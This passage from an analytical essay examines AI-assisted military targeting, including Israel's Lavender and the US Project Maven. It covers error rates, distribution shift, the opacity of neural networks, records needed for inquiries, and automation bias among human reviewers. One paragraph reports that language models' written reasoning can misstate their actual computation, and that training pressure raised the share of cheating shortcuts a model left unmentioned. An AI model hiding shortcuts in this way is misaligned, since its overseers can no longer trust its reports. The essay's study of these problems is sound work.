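It is unclear what the analysts counted as correct. +972 Magazine describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas" and elsewhere treats the remaining 10% as people outside the military wing. If the analysts accepted any affiliation, some of the men they counted as correctly identified could have been clerks or rescue workers. If one in ten of them was, the number wrongly marked would rise from 3,700 to 7,030, or 19%. The analysts may also have judged the sample from much the same phone records that Lavender used, in which case they would have repeated some of its mistakes.

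Lowering the threshold also raises the error rate, because it adds people the model rated less likely to be fighters than those already on the list. Suppose the army measured 90% accuracy on a list of 30,000, then lowered the threshold and added 7,000 people, of whom only 60% were fighters. The longer list would contain 3,000 + 2,800 = 5,800 wrong names, or 16%. Nobody has reported whether the army repeated the test after it changed the threshold.

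The sample seems to have tested only the first of several steps, whether a man was marked correctly. A strike on the right man also requires that he still have the phone and be at home. If each of these three conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the strike hits the intended man about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). When it doesn't, the people in the house die for no military gain. A commander who knows these odds should reduce the expected advantage accordingly before weighing it against the expected deaths.

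It is unclear whether people would have made fewer errors, because no one has published an error rate for the older method of incrimination. B. trusted the statistics more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and the psychological evidence on fear and fatigue gives him some support. Even if the older method was also wrong 10% of the time, an army that applied it to 50 commanders would have made about five mistakes. The software made it practical to accept the same rate for a list several hundred times as long.

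"No one has checked" is too strong for this case. By the officers' account, someone checked a random sample, which is more than most armies seem to do for their human analysts. But the test may have measured the wrong thing, and the army then changed the conditions and carried on. These failures make it easier to say who is answerable. The data science team or its superiors chose the loose label. Whoever authorised automatic use had been told to expect about one man in ten to be wrongly identified, and the officers who lowered the threshold on slow days knew what a lower threshold does.

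### The denial, and what has come out since

The Israeli military rejected these claims in 2024. It told +972 Magazine that its tools only assist officers, that an analyst must independently examine each target, and that it weighs the expected civilian harm of each attack individually. In a reply to the Guardian, it also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one.

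In its longer account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF does confirm that Lavender exists. It calls Lavender a general-purpose database that connects existing intelligence about "operatives in terror organizations". It says that the database is regularly updated and verified, that inclusion in it cannot by itself make someone a target, and that such tools reduce the risk of errors. The IDF gives no error rate from before or after it adopted them.

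A 2023 lecture is hard to reconcile with the statement to the Guardian. The head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, told an audience at Tel Aviv University about a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to people on lists of known militants. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained a recording and the slides, he said that the army had used it in May 2021 and that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture shows that an officer was describing this kind of prediction in public before the war, though not what the army did after October 2023.

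In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's term for expected civilian casualties. +972 Magazine's *'NAZA'* says that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. These interviews add witnesses but are not fully independent confirmation, because the same journalist found and interviewed the soldiers. The IDF replied that the testimony was anonymous and that nobody could verify whether these people had served.

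Two weeks later, a military official gave a different response. According to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), the official said that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had all worked in the first, with no access to the rest. This is a reasonable objection to their claims about how commanders approved strikes, but a much weaker one to their claims about labels, scores and thresholds, because intelligence staff identify the targets. The objection also assumes that the military knows where the interviewees served.

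In a formal seven-point rebuttal, reported by Ben Kimon (2026) in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, the IDF says that AI "has never independently selected targets" and that binding directives never authorised a fixed number of civilian deaths per target. But the officers said that a person approved each target in 20 seconds, not that the software acted alone. A busy operations room can also break a directive, so a denial about the rules doesn't settle what happened in practice.

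Both sides agree on the rule. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* says that no targeting decision should rest solely on a machine-learning tool's recommendation, and the IDF says that its procedures already forbid such decisions. They disagree about facts that records could probably settle: how long each file was open, what the threshold was each day, and what the sample of several hundred contained. The 10% figure will rest on anonymous testimony until the military releases those records.

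The army may have a better test available. +972 Magazine's later investigation, *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, describes an intelligence database of 47,653 people whom Israel considers active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Its sources said the list came from the groups' own internal documents, which the journalists could not verify. Somebody with access could compare those names with the people Lavender marked. The documents would contain errors, and a name on a list doesn't show what that person does, but they would be evidence that did not come from the model or its phone records.

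### When past strikes become the next training set

The record of a strike can become a training label. Suppose an army starts with 1,000 correctly labelled militants. Its model marks 1,000 more people, 100 of whom are civilians. The army kills them all and records all 1,000 as militants. The next model learns from 2,000 examples, of which 5% are wrong. If it has learned from those 100 civilians to treat bakers and ambulance drivers as suspicious, it may be wrong about 150 of the next 1,000 people it marks. Once the army has killed them and recorded them as militants too, 250 of the 3,000 labels will be wrong. The army's own figures will show no decline in accuracy, because it has recorded everyone it killed as a militant.

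Nobody has shown that Israel trained Lavender on its own strikes. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use. If there was none, this loop would not have arisen, but the model would have kept making the same mistakes.

Labels drawn from military records may be wrong because armies have often been too ready to count the dead as combatants. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. In Gaza, the retired Israeli general Itzhak Brik, quoted by Common Dreams, said that official announcements routinely described people as terrorists who were not. The intelligence database recorded about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025.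 Yet Ben Daniel's opinion essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) reports that the army's deputy chief of staff described all of the roughly 70,000 people killed by early 2026 as terrorists. The dates differ, and the database may miss fighters whom Israel could not name, but this could not explain so large a gap. A model trained on labels from the database would learn something very different from one trained on labels that followed the deputy chief's description.

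The IDF says it assesses the aftermath of strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents as a result. According to Ben Daniel, the army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days alone, so even 900 reviews would cover only 6% of that number. Reviewers also tend to examine strikes that somebody has complained about. To measure an error rate, they would need to pick strikes at random, including ones that everyone believes went well. The people who decide what goes into the record, and how sure they must be, are answerable for what a later model learns from it.

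### Why a good test score may not last

Validation means testing a trained model on data it has not seen that resemble the conditions of its use. Engineers often test on unseen data that do not resemble those conditions. If they shuffle the frames of one drone video and split them between the training set and the test set, the model will have trained on frames nearly identical to the test frames, taken a second earlier. It will do very well, but the result will be little evidence of how it will perform on next month's video from another valley.

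A difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use is called distribution shift. War causes a great deal of it. The commander of Unit 8200 wrote a book, which came out in 2021 under a pen name, on how to build a "target machine". +972 Magazine reports that his examples of suspicious features included changing phones every few months and moving house frequently. In peacetime those might well be signs of a man in hiding. After the bombing started, most of Gaza's population fled their homes, and families lost, shared and swapped phones. (The book is a general guide, so Lavender may have used other features.)

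Here is what that could do to an imaginary model that scores 100,000 men, of whom 2,000 are fighters:

| | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on pre-war data | 1,600 | 196 | 89% |
| In the war, civilians on the move | 1,600 | 1,960 | 45% |
| In the war, fighters also more careful | 1,000 | 1,960 | 34% |

The model did not change between the rows. It flagged 0.2% of civilians in the test and 2% in the war, because ordinary people had begun to live like fugitives. An engineer who reran the old test would still get 89%, and would notice the increase only by taking a new sample from the war.

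The US Air Force ran into a milder version of this problem in a test, and nobody died. Defense One reported in 2021 that an experimental program had been trained to find a missile in images taken at an angle. On images taken from almost directly overhead, showing several missiles, it was correct about 25% of the time. According to Major General Daniel Simpson, its confidence had been 90%. He blamed the people who had chosen the training data, which seems fair, because someone had to know which sensors the program would use.

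### Maven's detectors and the tank story

The best-known figures for Maven come from Katrina Manson's reporting for Bloomberg in early 2024. Human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are now out of date because image models have improved so quickly, and they do not include how often Maven flagged something that was not a tank. Most later public figures measure speed rather than how many of the targets were real.

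The old numbers show that one overall accuracy figure is not enough. A commander in Norway in January needed to know how accurate Maven was in snow, and whoever gave her its results was accountable for including that figure. But even these numbers don't show that people should have done the work alone. A detector that recognises 60% of tanks but searches a hundred times as much ground as a person may find many more of them, and an analyst can reject the tractors it mistakes for tanks.

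People often illustrate the risk of unchecked training data with a story that has no documented source, about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. In the story, the network passed every test but failed in the field. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the ones without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The writer Gwern Branwen traced versions of the story back decades and found that the country, the weather and the ending varied, and that nobody could produce the original experiment.

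An image classifier can learn to rely on where its training images came from rather than what they show. John Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 that a network reading chest X-rays for pneumonia could also identify which hospital system an image came from, and that it often did worse on images from elsewhere. Pneumonia was more common among patients at some hospitals than others, so recognising the hospital helped predict pneumonia in the original data. A detector trained on enemy vehicles filmed by one drone and friendly vehicles filmed by another could similarly learn to distinguish the drones rather than the vehicles.

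### Who tests these systems, and what a proper test needs

In the Lavender case, the people who checked the system belonged to the same intelligence service that wanted the targets. The United States has an office meant to prevent this, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to judge major weapons under realistic conditions and independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support, saying this would save money and speed up new weapons. The armed services still run their own tests, but fewer outsiders are left to challenge the results. Hegseth is accountable for the cuts, and Congress is accountable for whether it accepts them.

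Legal review is another check. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law, and the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Lawyers can ask for error rates, but they usually depend on engineers to produce them. It is also debatable whether a database that helps analysts counts as a means of warfare. If it doesn't, an army could use it without this review. A review done before the last software update, or before someone lowered the threshold, covers a different system from the one in use.

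A vendor knows its model best and can test it on the pictures or records it has, but it wants the sale and may never see the classified data on which the customer runs the model. The vendor is answerable for disclosing what it tested and where the model failed, though whether a court could hold it liable is a separate question. The customer is answerable for testing the model again where it will be used.

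A proper test of a system that scores people would start with a written definition of a lawful target. Analysts would judge each case without seeing the score, using evidence that the model did not use. They would need to check people on both sides of the threshold that officers actually apply, and to check every step from the record to the man in the house. They would also need to test separately the groups most likely to resemble fighters, such as police officers, rescue workers and journalists, because a random sample of several hundred people might include only two or three of them. To be 95% confident that the system gets fewer than 1% of a group wrong, they would need to check about 300 of its members and find no errors.

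Much of this is impossible in the first days of a war, and some labels will never be certain. But the duty of precautions requires only what is feasible. If an analyst needs four hours to check a file properly, 30 analysts can check 300 files in a 40-hour week. By the officers' account, the Israeli army checked several hundred names in October 2023. It could have done so again each time it changed the threshold.

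## Why large computations are hard to explain after an error

The third premise of the argument is that a targeting model's computations are too large for anyone to read. This is true even of small models. ResNet-50, an image classifier that Microsoft researchers published in 2015, has about 25 million parameters and does roughly four billion multiplications to classify one image. A person checking one multiplication per second without stopping would need more than 120 years.

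A full printout of the model's four billion steps would consist of lines such as "multiply 0.413 by −0.027 and add the result to 1.06". If the model had mistaken a milk tanker for a missile launcher, every line could still be correct, and none would refer to a truck. The number of steps matters less, because a laptop can repeat them all in under a second and get the same score.

### Rules, parameters and mixed-up features

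A program could score people without any machine learning. It might give a man one point for social-media contact with a known soldier, half a point for each call to a number on a watch list, and one point for each trip near a military base, and flag anyone who reaches seven. Christo, the man in Airwars' fictional case, made six calls and three trips, so with one such contact he would score 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. An investigator could write out these steps in a few lines. She would see that he could not have reached seven without the trips, and could ask who decided that a trip near a base was worth a point and whether that person had thought about delivery drivers.

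A trained neural network might also give Christo a seven, but none of its parameters would correspond to "one point per trip". The network would multiply the number of trips by hundreds of parameters, combine the results with everything else in his record, and repeat this process through many layers. Engineers call the intermediate numbers units. An investigator might hope to find one unit that rises when, for example, a picture contains a launch tube, and check what made it rise.

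Often no single unit in a network corresponds to a single feature. A unit may respond to several unrelated things, and a feature may show up as small changes in many units. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic showed in 2022 how this can happen in very small networks. For example, a network with two units can represent three features if each has its own combination: wheels raise unit 1, tubes lower unit 1 and raise unit 2, and netting lowers both. This works as long as the features seldom appear together. But someone who looks only at unit 1 and sees it fall can't tell whether the cause was tubes or netting.

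*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if it has more connections than a person could examine, or if engineers retrain it so often that each version is obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it. It is opaque in principle if nobody can understand it, for instance because no one can say what its layers mean or because it rewrites its own program while running. Wood and Rebera think that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. "In principle" seems too strong when the only obstacle is not knowing what the layers mean, since researchers have begun to work some of that out.

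Some machine-learned models are easy to explain. A single small decision tree is as easy to follow as the points system above, but in a random forest of 500 trees, each ten questions deep, one phone's score depends on 5,000 answers. Hand-written rules can also have opaque parts. A rule to flag any vehicle carrying a launcher is only as clear as the image model that detects launchers.

### Heat maps

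Several methods try to summarise what influenced an output, so investigators don't have to read the parameters. For images, the usual method is a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that supposedly affected the score most. If a model classified a tanker as a launcher and the heat map marks a ladder on the tanker's roof most strongly, the investigator has a possible cause to examine.

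She should first check whether the map reflects the model at all. One way is to scramble the model's parameters and redraw the map, which should change greatly if it depends on what the model has learned. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, cites a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some heat maps could be insensitive to the parameters. It also describes a test by Hooker and colleagues, who removed the features that each method ranked highest and retrained the models. Several methods did little better than a random ranking.

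Researchers can also delete the hottest pixels first and measure how fast the model's confidence falls. Results vary widely. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that on 200 pictures of hand signs, confidence collapsed about 2.6 times faster than with random deletion, and that scrambling the last stages of the network did destroy the maps. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared four network designs and reports that removing the hottest tenth of the pixels cut confidence by 49 percentage points in one design and by less than five in another. An army would therefore have to test the maps on its own detector, and again whenever it changed the design.

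Even the deletion test is open to doubt, because a picture with a hole in it is unlike anything in the training data. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) raises this problem and warns that a few sample maps cannot show whether a method is informative. Three convincing maps in a contractor's report would therefore prove very little.

A heat map can land on the right object and still misrepresent the evidence the model used, though people naturally trust such a map. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that annotators can mark where an object is but not which evidence the model relied on. If a detector recognises launchers by the dirt tracks they stand on, a neat map of the vehicle is wrong because an accurate one would highlight the track.

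The most relevant test for an inquiry comes from medicine. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) examined whether heat maps help identify the X-rays that a classifier gets wrong when it moves to another hospital. The study covered two network designs, three ways of drawing the maps and three sites. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it ruled out improvements over the model's own confidence of more than 0.011 for an error detector set up in advance, and more than 0.024 even after local adjustment. A drone's image model faces a similar change when it is used in a new valley, though militaries don't publish tests of this kind.

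### Attributions, circuits and written reasoning

When a score comes from records instead of pictures, analysts can use feature attribution, which divides the score among the inputs. A popular version uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It adds the inputs in every possible order and credits each one with the average amount by which it raised the score. Suppose a model gives a man 0.1 with no information about him, 0.2 from his calls alone, 0.3 from his trips alone and 0.7 from both:

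- Calls: ½ × [(0.2 − 0.1) + (0.7 − 0.3)] = 0.25
- Trips: ½ × [(0.3 − 0.1) + (0.7 − 0.2)] = 0.35

The credits add up to 0.6, the full rise in the score. But half of that rise came from the combination of calls and trips, and the formula splits that half evenly between them whether or not that makes sense.

The credits also depend on what "no information" means. Three trips past a base look unusual and get a lot of credit when a man is compared with the average resident of the country, but they get almost none when he is compared with his neighbours, who all pass the base on the way to market. The score is the same either way, so an army defending a strike and a lawyer challenging it could give different attributions that are both correct.

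Attributions can still help people find errors. When the phone of Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist, was scored as a courier's, a good attribution would presumably have pointed to his travel, and anyone who knew his job could then have seen the mistake.

In circuit tracing, researchers try to follow the computation itself. They train a more readable model to imitate the network's units, work out what its features represent, and draw a graph of which features activated which others as the network produced an answer. They then suppress a feature in the original network to check whether the answer changes as expected from the graph. Anthropic published such graphs for one of its Claude models in March 2025. It found them satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours. The tools have probably improved since then.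 But researchers can choose prompts that suit their method, whereas an inquiry would need the method to work on whatever the model received before a particular strike.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An investigator can read this reasoning in minutes, but it may not match the computation. One of Anthropic's graphs showed a model adding 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one. Training can make such mismatches worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning raised the share of cheating shortcuts the model did not mention from 11.2% to 36.4%.

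A simpler and often better method is to run the model again with part of the input changed. If Christo's score falls from seven to five without the three trips, the trips made the difference between a flag and no flag, whatever happened inside the network. Engineers could try a thousand such changes in an afternoon, but they would need the original model and inputs. It is unclear whether anyone kept these after the best-documented American case.

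### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to an attack that had killed three US service members in Jordan. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, a strike on a parked car killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away.

Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that algorithms from Project Maven had helped find the targets. Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* reported that the algorithms had narrowed down the targets for the whole night's strikes. Moore said the software did not verify targets, that people checked every step, and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off".

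The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. In December 2024, the *Quarterly Civilian Harm Report* (2024) of CJTF-OIR, the American-led task force in Iraq and Syria, found that the strikes near al-Qaim and a Syrian town had more likely than not killed two civilians. The Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025) counted one death, of a man in al-Qaim. According to its entry, airborne sensors had a clear view of the strike, but the unit involved did not interview witnesses or visit the site. The entry does not mention AI.

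Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about the strike, a CENTCOM spokesperson said a comprehensive internal investigation had produced "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) reports that CENTCOM also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the collateral damage estimate.

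The two statements about AI could both be true, though Airwars thinks they appear to contradict each other. If strike files have no place to record that software proposed a target, an investigator will find no indication of AI in them whether or not it was involved, so "no indication" would not be evidence either way. Moore may also have been speaking loosely, and Maven could have helped with the night's targets as a group without picking out this car.

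It is unclear whether there was a targeting error. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* notes that most sources said al-Rawi belonged to no armed group, though one listed him among a brigade's "martyrs". The US military counts him as a civilian but does not say in its published entries what it believed the car was. If the car was a lawful target, al-Rawi was a bystander, and an inquiry should examine the collateral damage estimate. If it was an ordinary car, a person or a system misidentified it.

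### Opacity, secrecy and missing records

As far as the public record shows, the inquiry into al-Rawi's death never reached the point where a neural network's opacity could matter. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that CENTCOM's answer implied that the command was not keeping records of its targeting assessments and could not trace the intelligence behind a strike. That is the natural reading, but the spokesperson might have lacked access to a classified file, and outsiders cannot tell whether a record is missing or secret.

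In another case the military found out what happened but kept much of it secret. In 2023 American forces in Syria killed a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, whom they had mistaken for an al-Qaeda target. Investigators interviewed more than forty witnesses and travelled to Iraq and Jordan. CENTCOM announced that its forces had misidentified him and had complied with the law of armed conflict, but said it could not share many of the facts and findings because they involved classified information.

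Secrecy, opacity and missing records need different remedies. A court or legislature may be able to make a military show a secret file to people with security clearance. Research may make neural networks easier to explain, and testing can show where they fail even if nobody can explain how they work. A record that was never made can't be recovered later, so a military has to decide to keep records before anyone knows that a strike went wrong.

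Under a Department of Defense instruction issued six weeks before the al-Qaim strike, the department archives accurate data on its operations as far as practicable, and one purpose of an assessment is to identify the causes of civilian harm. An assessor would struggle to identify the cause of a mistaken strike without knowing where the target came from. Yet Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of these assessments, says they have not examined the technology used in choosing targets. The software's contribution can be labelled, because the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, has since created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products.

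### People and dogs are opaque too

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that armies already manage without transparency, since humans are "fundamentally opaque" and soldiers still trust one another. Wood compares an AI system to a combat dog. The handler can't explain what goes on in the dog's head, but she has trained with it, has a sense of when it might misbehave, and decides when to take off the muzzle. If the dog attacks the wrong person, she is accountable. Wood wants operators to act as handlers by taking part in a system's training, trying to trick it into errors, and helping to find the fault after a mission goes wrong.

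Wood and Rebera add that a commander should leave an opaque system off unless it clearly improves matters, and should not use one without some understanding of the mistakes it might make. In one of their examples, a system flags an unarmed man as a threat. An operator sees on video that he has no weapon and prevents an attack, without knowing what caused the error. This approach works well when the operator can check the facts herself, but it doesn't help much with a score like Lavender's, because video rarely shows whether a man belongs to an armed group.

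Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. A fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once, an enemy can poison the training data, and a software error is more likely than a dog's to point to a wider defect. The lack of feedback seems at least as serious. A dog handler sees within seconds whether the dog has gone for the right man, and sees this many times in training. An analyst may never learn that a strike killed a baker, so her sense of knowing the system could just be automation bias. Unlike a dog, the model can also be replaced overnight by a software update.

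So a person can still answer for an opaque system if the army has given them a real chance to learn how it fails. Probably few of the people who use Maven across the US combatant commands helped train it. By Wood's standard, an inquiry should therefore ask who put them in charge of it, though how much blame anyone deserves also depends on what they knew.

Investigators can question a person and a court can punish one. A common reply to such comparisons is that this makes people accountable in a way that programs are not, which is partly right. Masto's case shows how much questioning an inquiry can do. But people are often wrong about why they did something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave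 its position as a reason. Similarly, no one on the *Vincennes* could give a good explanation for the false reports of a descent.

Witnesses are more useful for establishing facts. They can tell an inquiry who briefed them, what they looked at and whether they checked the no-strike list, and investigators can compare their accounts. A model cannot provide most of this information, but if it was saved, investigators can restore it to its exact state at the time of the strike and test whether a clearer photograph would have changed its output. They cannot run the same test on an analyst, because they cannot recreate her state of mind that night, including how tired she was.

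Punishment is also a real difference. Someone who fears a court martial may take more care, and a bereaved family may want to see a person answer for the death. But a court can punish the people who built, bought or used the model, just as it can punish a dog's handler. The network's opacity protects them only if it stops investigators from learning what they did and what they could have foreseen, and for most of that investigators need documents and test results. (Armies also seem to make little use of their power to punish, to judge by the Pentagon's casualty files.)

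### Records that would let an inquiry reconstruct an error

An inquiry could learn a great deal about a mistaken strike from a fairly short list of records:

| Record | What an inquiry could find out |
|---|---|
| The model version, a copy of its parameters, the threshold and other settings | Whether the army used the system it had tested, and who last changed it |
| The inputs as they stood at the time, such as images, phone records and translations | Whether the data were wrong, and which of them made the difference to the score |
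| The scores, including those of people and objects below the threshold | How close the decision was, and whether the same fault affected other targets |
| What the operator saw, for how long, and what she did | Whether a warning reached her, and whether she had time to act on it |
| An identifier that connects all of this to the strike | Whether software proposed the target at all |

The European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, contains a civilian version of such a list. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometrics will have to log the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

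Most language models choose words partly at random, so the army should save the original output as well as the means of producing it again. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the army may have no copy of it, and vendors retire old models. The contract would have to require the vendor to keep any version that contributed to a strike.

Storage is a minor problem. If the records for each proposed target took up 50 megabytes, a headquarters that processed 1,000 targets a day would produce about 18 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. Full drone video would need much more space. The army would have to guard the logs, because an enemy who stole them would learn a lot. People outside the targeting cell should also hold a copy that the cell can't edit.

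The identifier would take up almost no space. If CENTCOM had attached one to each target that Maven proposed on 2 February 2024 and copied it into the strike files, CENTCOM could have told al-Rawi's family whether the car was one of those targets.

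## How people check a machine's recommendation before a strike

The person who reviews a target before a strike can prevent the strike if the target is wrong. When critics ask who controls a system like Maven, officials usually point to this reviewer. It is fair to hold the reviewer responsible for the result only if the army gave them a real chance to find the mistake.

### What a real check needs

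A reviewer needs to check a machine's recommendations against evidence the machine did not use. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who checks them against fresh imagery and catches four in five errors will leave 20 wrong targets on the list. If she instead checks them against the database the system used, every target will match and all 100 errors will remain.

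If an analyst spends half an hour checking each target, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, which is a week's work for 13 analysts. If the system proposes 1,000 new targets every day, the army needs 63 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Checking 5,000 a day, Maven's reported capacity, would take 313. An army that buys the software to reduce staff may therefore have to hire many of them back as reviewers or accept worse reviews.

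The reviewer also needs the authority to stop a strike, or at least to make the commander respond to her doubts. Under American doctrine, a commander may go ahead even when the intelligence agencies reply with doubts. This is defensible because somebody has to decide, but it means the value of the check depends on the commander's willingness to listen.

If the system's error rate is known, an analyst can judge how closely to check its recommendations, and her superiors can tell whether she is checking them at all. When one recommendation in ten is wrong, an analyst who has reviewed 200 should have rejected about 20. If she has rejected none, the chance that all 200 were correct is less than one in a billion. Anyone with the log of her decisions could see this without understanding the model.

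Airports test their baggage screeners by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. An army could test its target reviewers in a similar way by planting known schools and bakeries among the proposed targets, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing them all before anyone fires.

### Deferring to machines and ignoring them

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with a machine against other evidence. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than they are.

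In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested for automation bias (trusting a machine too much) and algorithm aversion (trusting it too little). Their sample was 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify aircraft, then got advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. Some were told that the adviser was highly competent, others that it was less so.

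People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so it does not show that a short introductory course on Maven would do more harm than no course. The difficulty of the task also affected the answers, as did the description of the adviser, so an army should be careful about what it lets a vendor tell its analysts.

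*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports another pair of experiments, in which participants in a simulation had to tell enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty and decide whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them. It disagreed at random, so its advice was worthless, but participants reversed their decisions most of the time when it disagreed. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference. Participants trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one.

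Following random advice can make someone who is usually right much less accurate. Suppose that an analyst identifies 70% of people correctly and a robot contradicts her in a random half of cases. If she accepts its answer in 60% of those disagreements, her accuracy falls to 58%.

Neither of these studies set out to recruit soldiers, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They found that the cadets were less prone to bias, and better at judging when to trust the algorithm, than 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

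Kahn and her co-authors tentatively credit the cadets' training, which includes courses on AI and on high-stakes decisions. Other explanations are possible. The public survey was over by June 2023, so the cadets had two more years to get used to AI and its mistakes. Only 45% of the cadets invited took part, in exchange for a very small amount of course credit. A twelve-minute survey also can't show what the same people would do when tired and with many targets left to review.

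*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, also found people wary of machines. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and nobody who had the robot adviser reported following it blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence, because people are poor at noticing what has influenced them, and Holbrook's participants might also have denied following the machine blindly.

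Distrusting software can also get people killed. Kahn and colleagues give the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of algorithm aversion. The example is imperfect because the ship's system had the plane's altitude right but did not recommend holding fire. Still, an army that trained its analysts to distrust every recommendation would lose any lives the software could save.

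Reviewers can also become worse at catching errors as the system becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. So when an army improves its model, it also needs to keep reviewers alert, for example by planting errors.

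Kahn and colleagues regard automation bias as a human error, except where procedures tell operators to carry out recommendations without thinking. They think reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to review Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had accepted. If a commander decides that any score above a certain threshold is enough, an analyst who approves every target above it is following orders, and the commander is answerable for the threshold.

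### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. The Patriot system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the soldiers believed it was heading for them. They queried the plane's transponder and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and the battery was without its own communications equipment, which could have given them more information about the surrounding airspace. The British inquiry also found that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

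Ten days later another Patriot battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system mistook his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

Horowitz and Kahn describe these accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but it is hard to blame them much, because they had almost no time and no independent evidence, and they thought they would die if they hesitated. The people who designed the training and sent out a battery without its communications equipment had far longer to think. By the second shootdown, the army also knew that the system could mistake a friendly plane for a missile.

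### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab while children were in class. The target was a building and American planners had been preparing for weeks, so nobody faced the minute-long deadline that the Patriot crews had.

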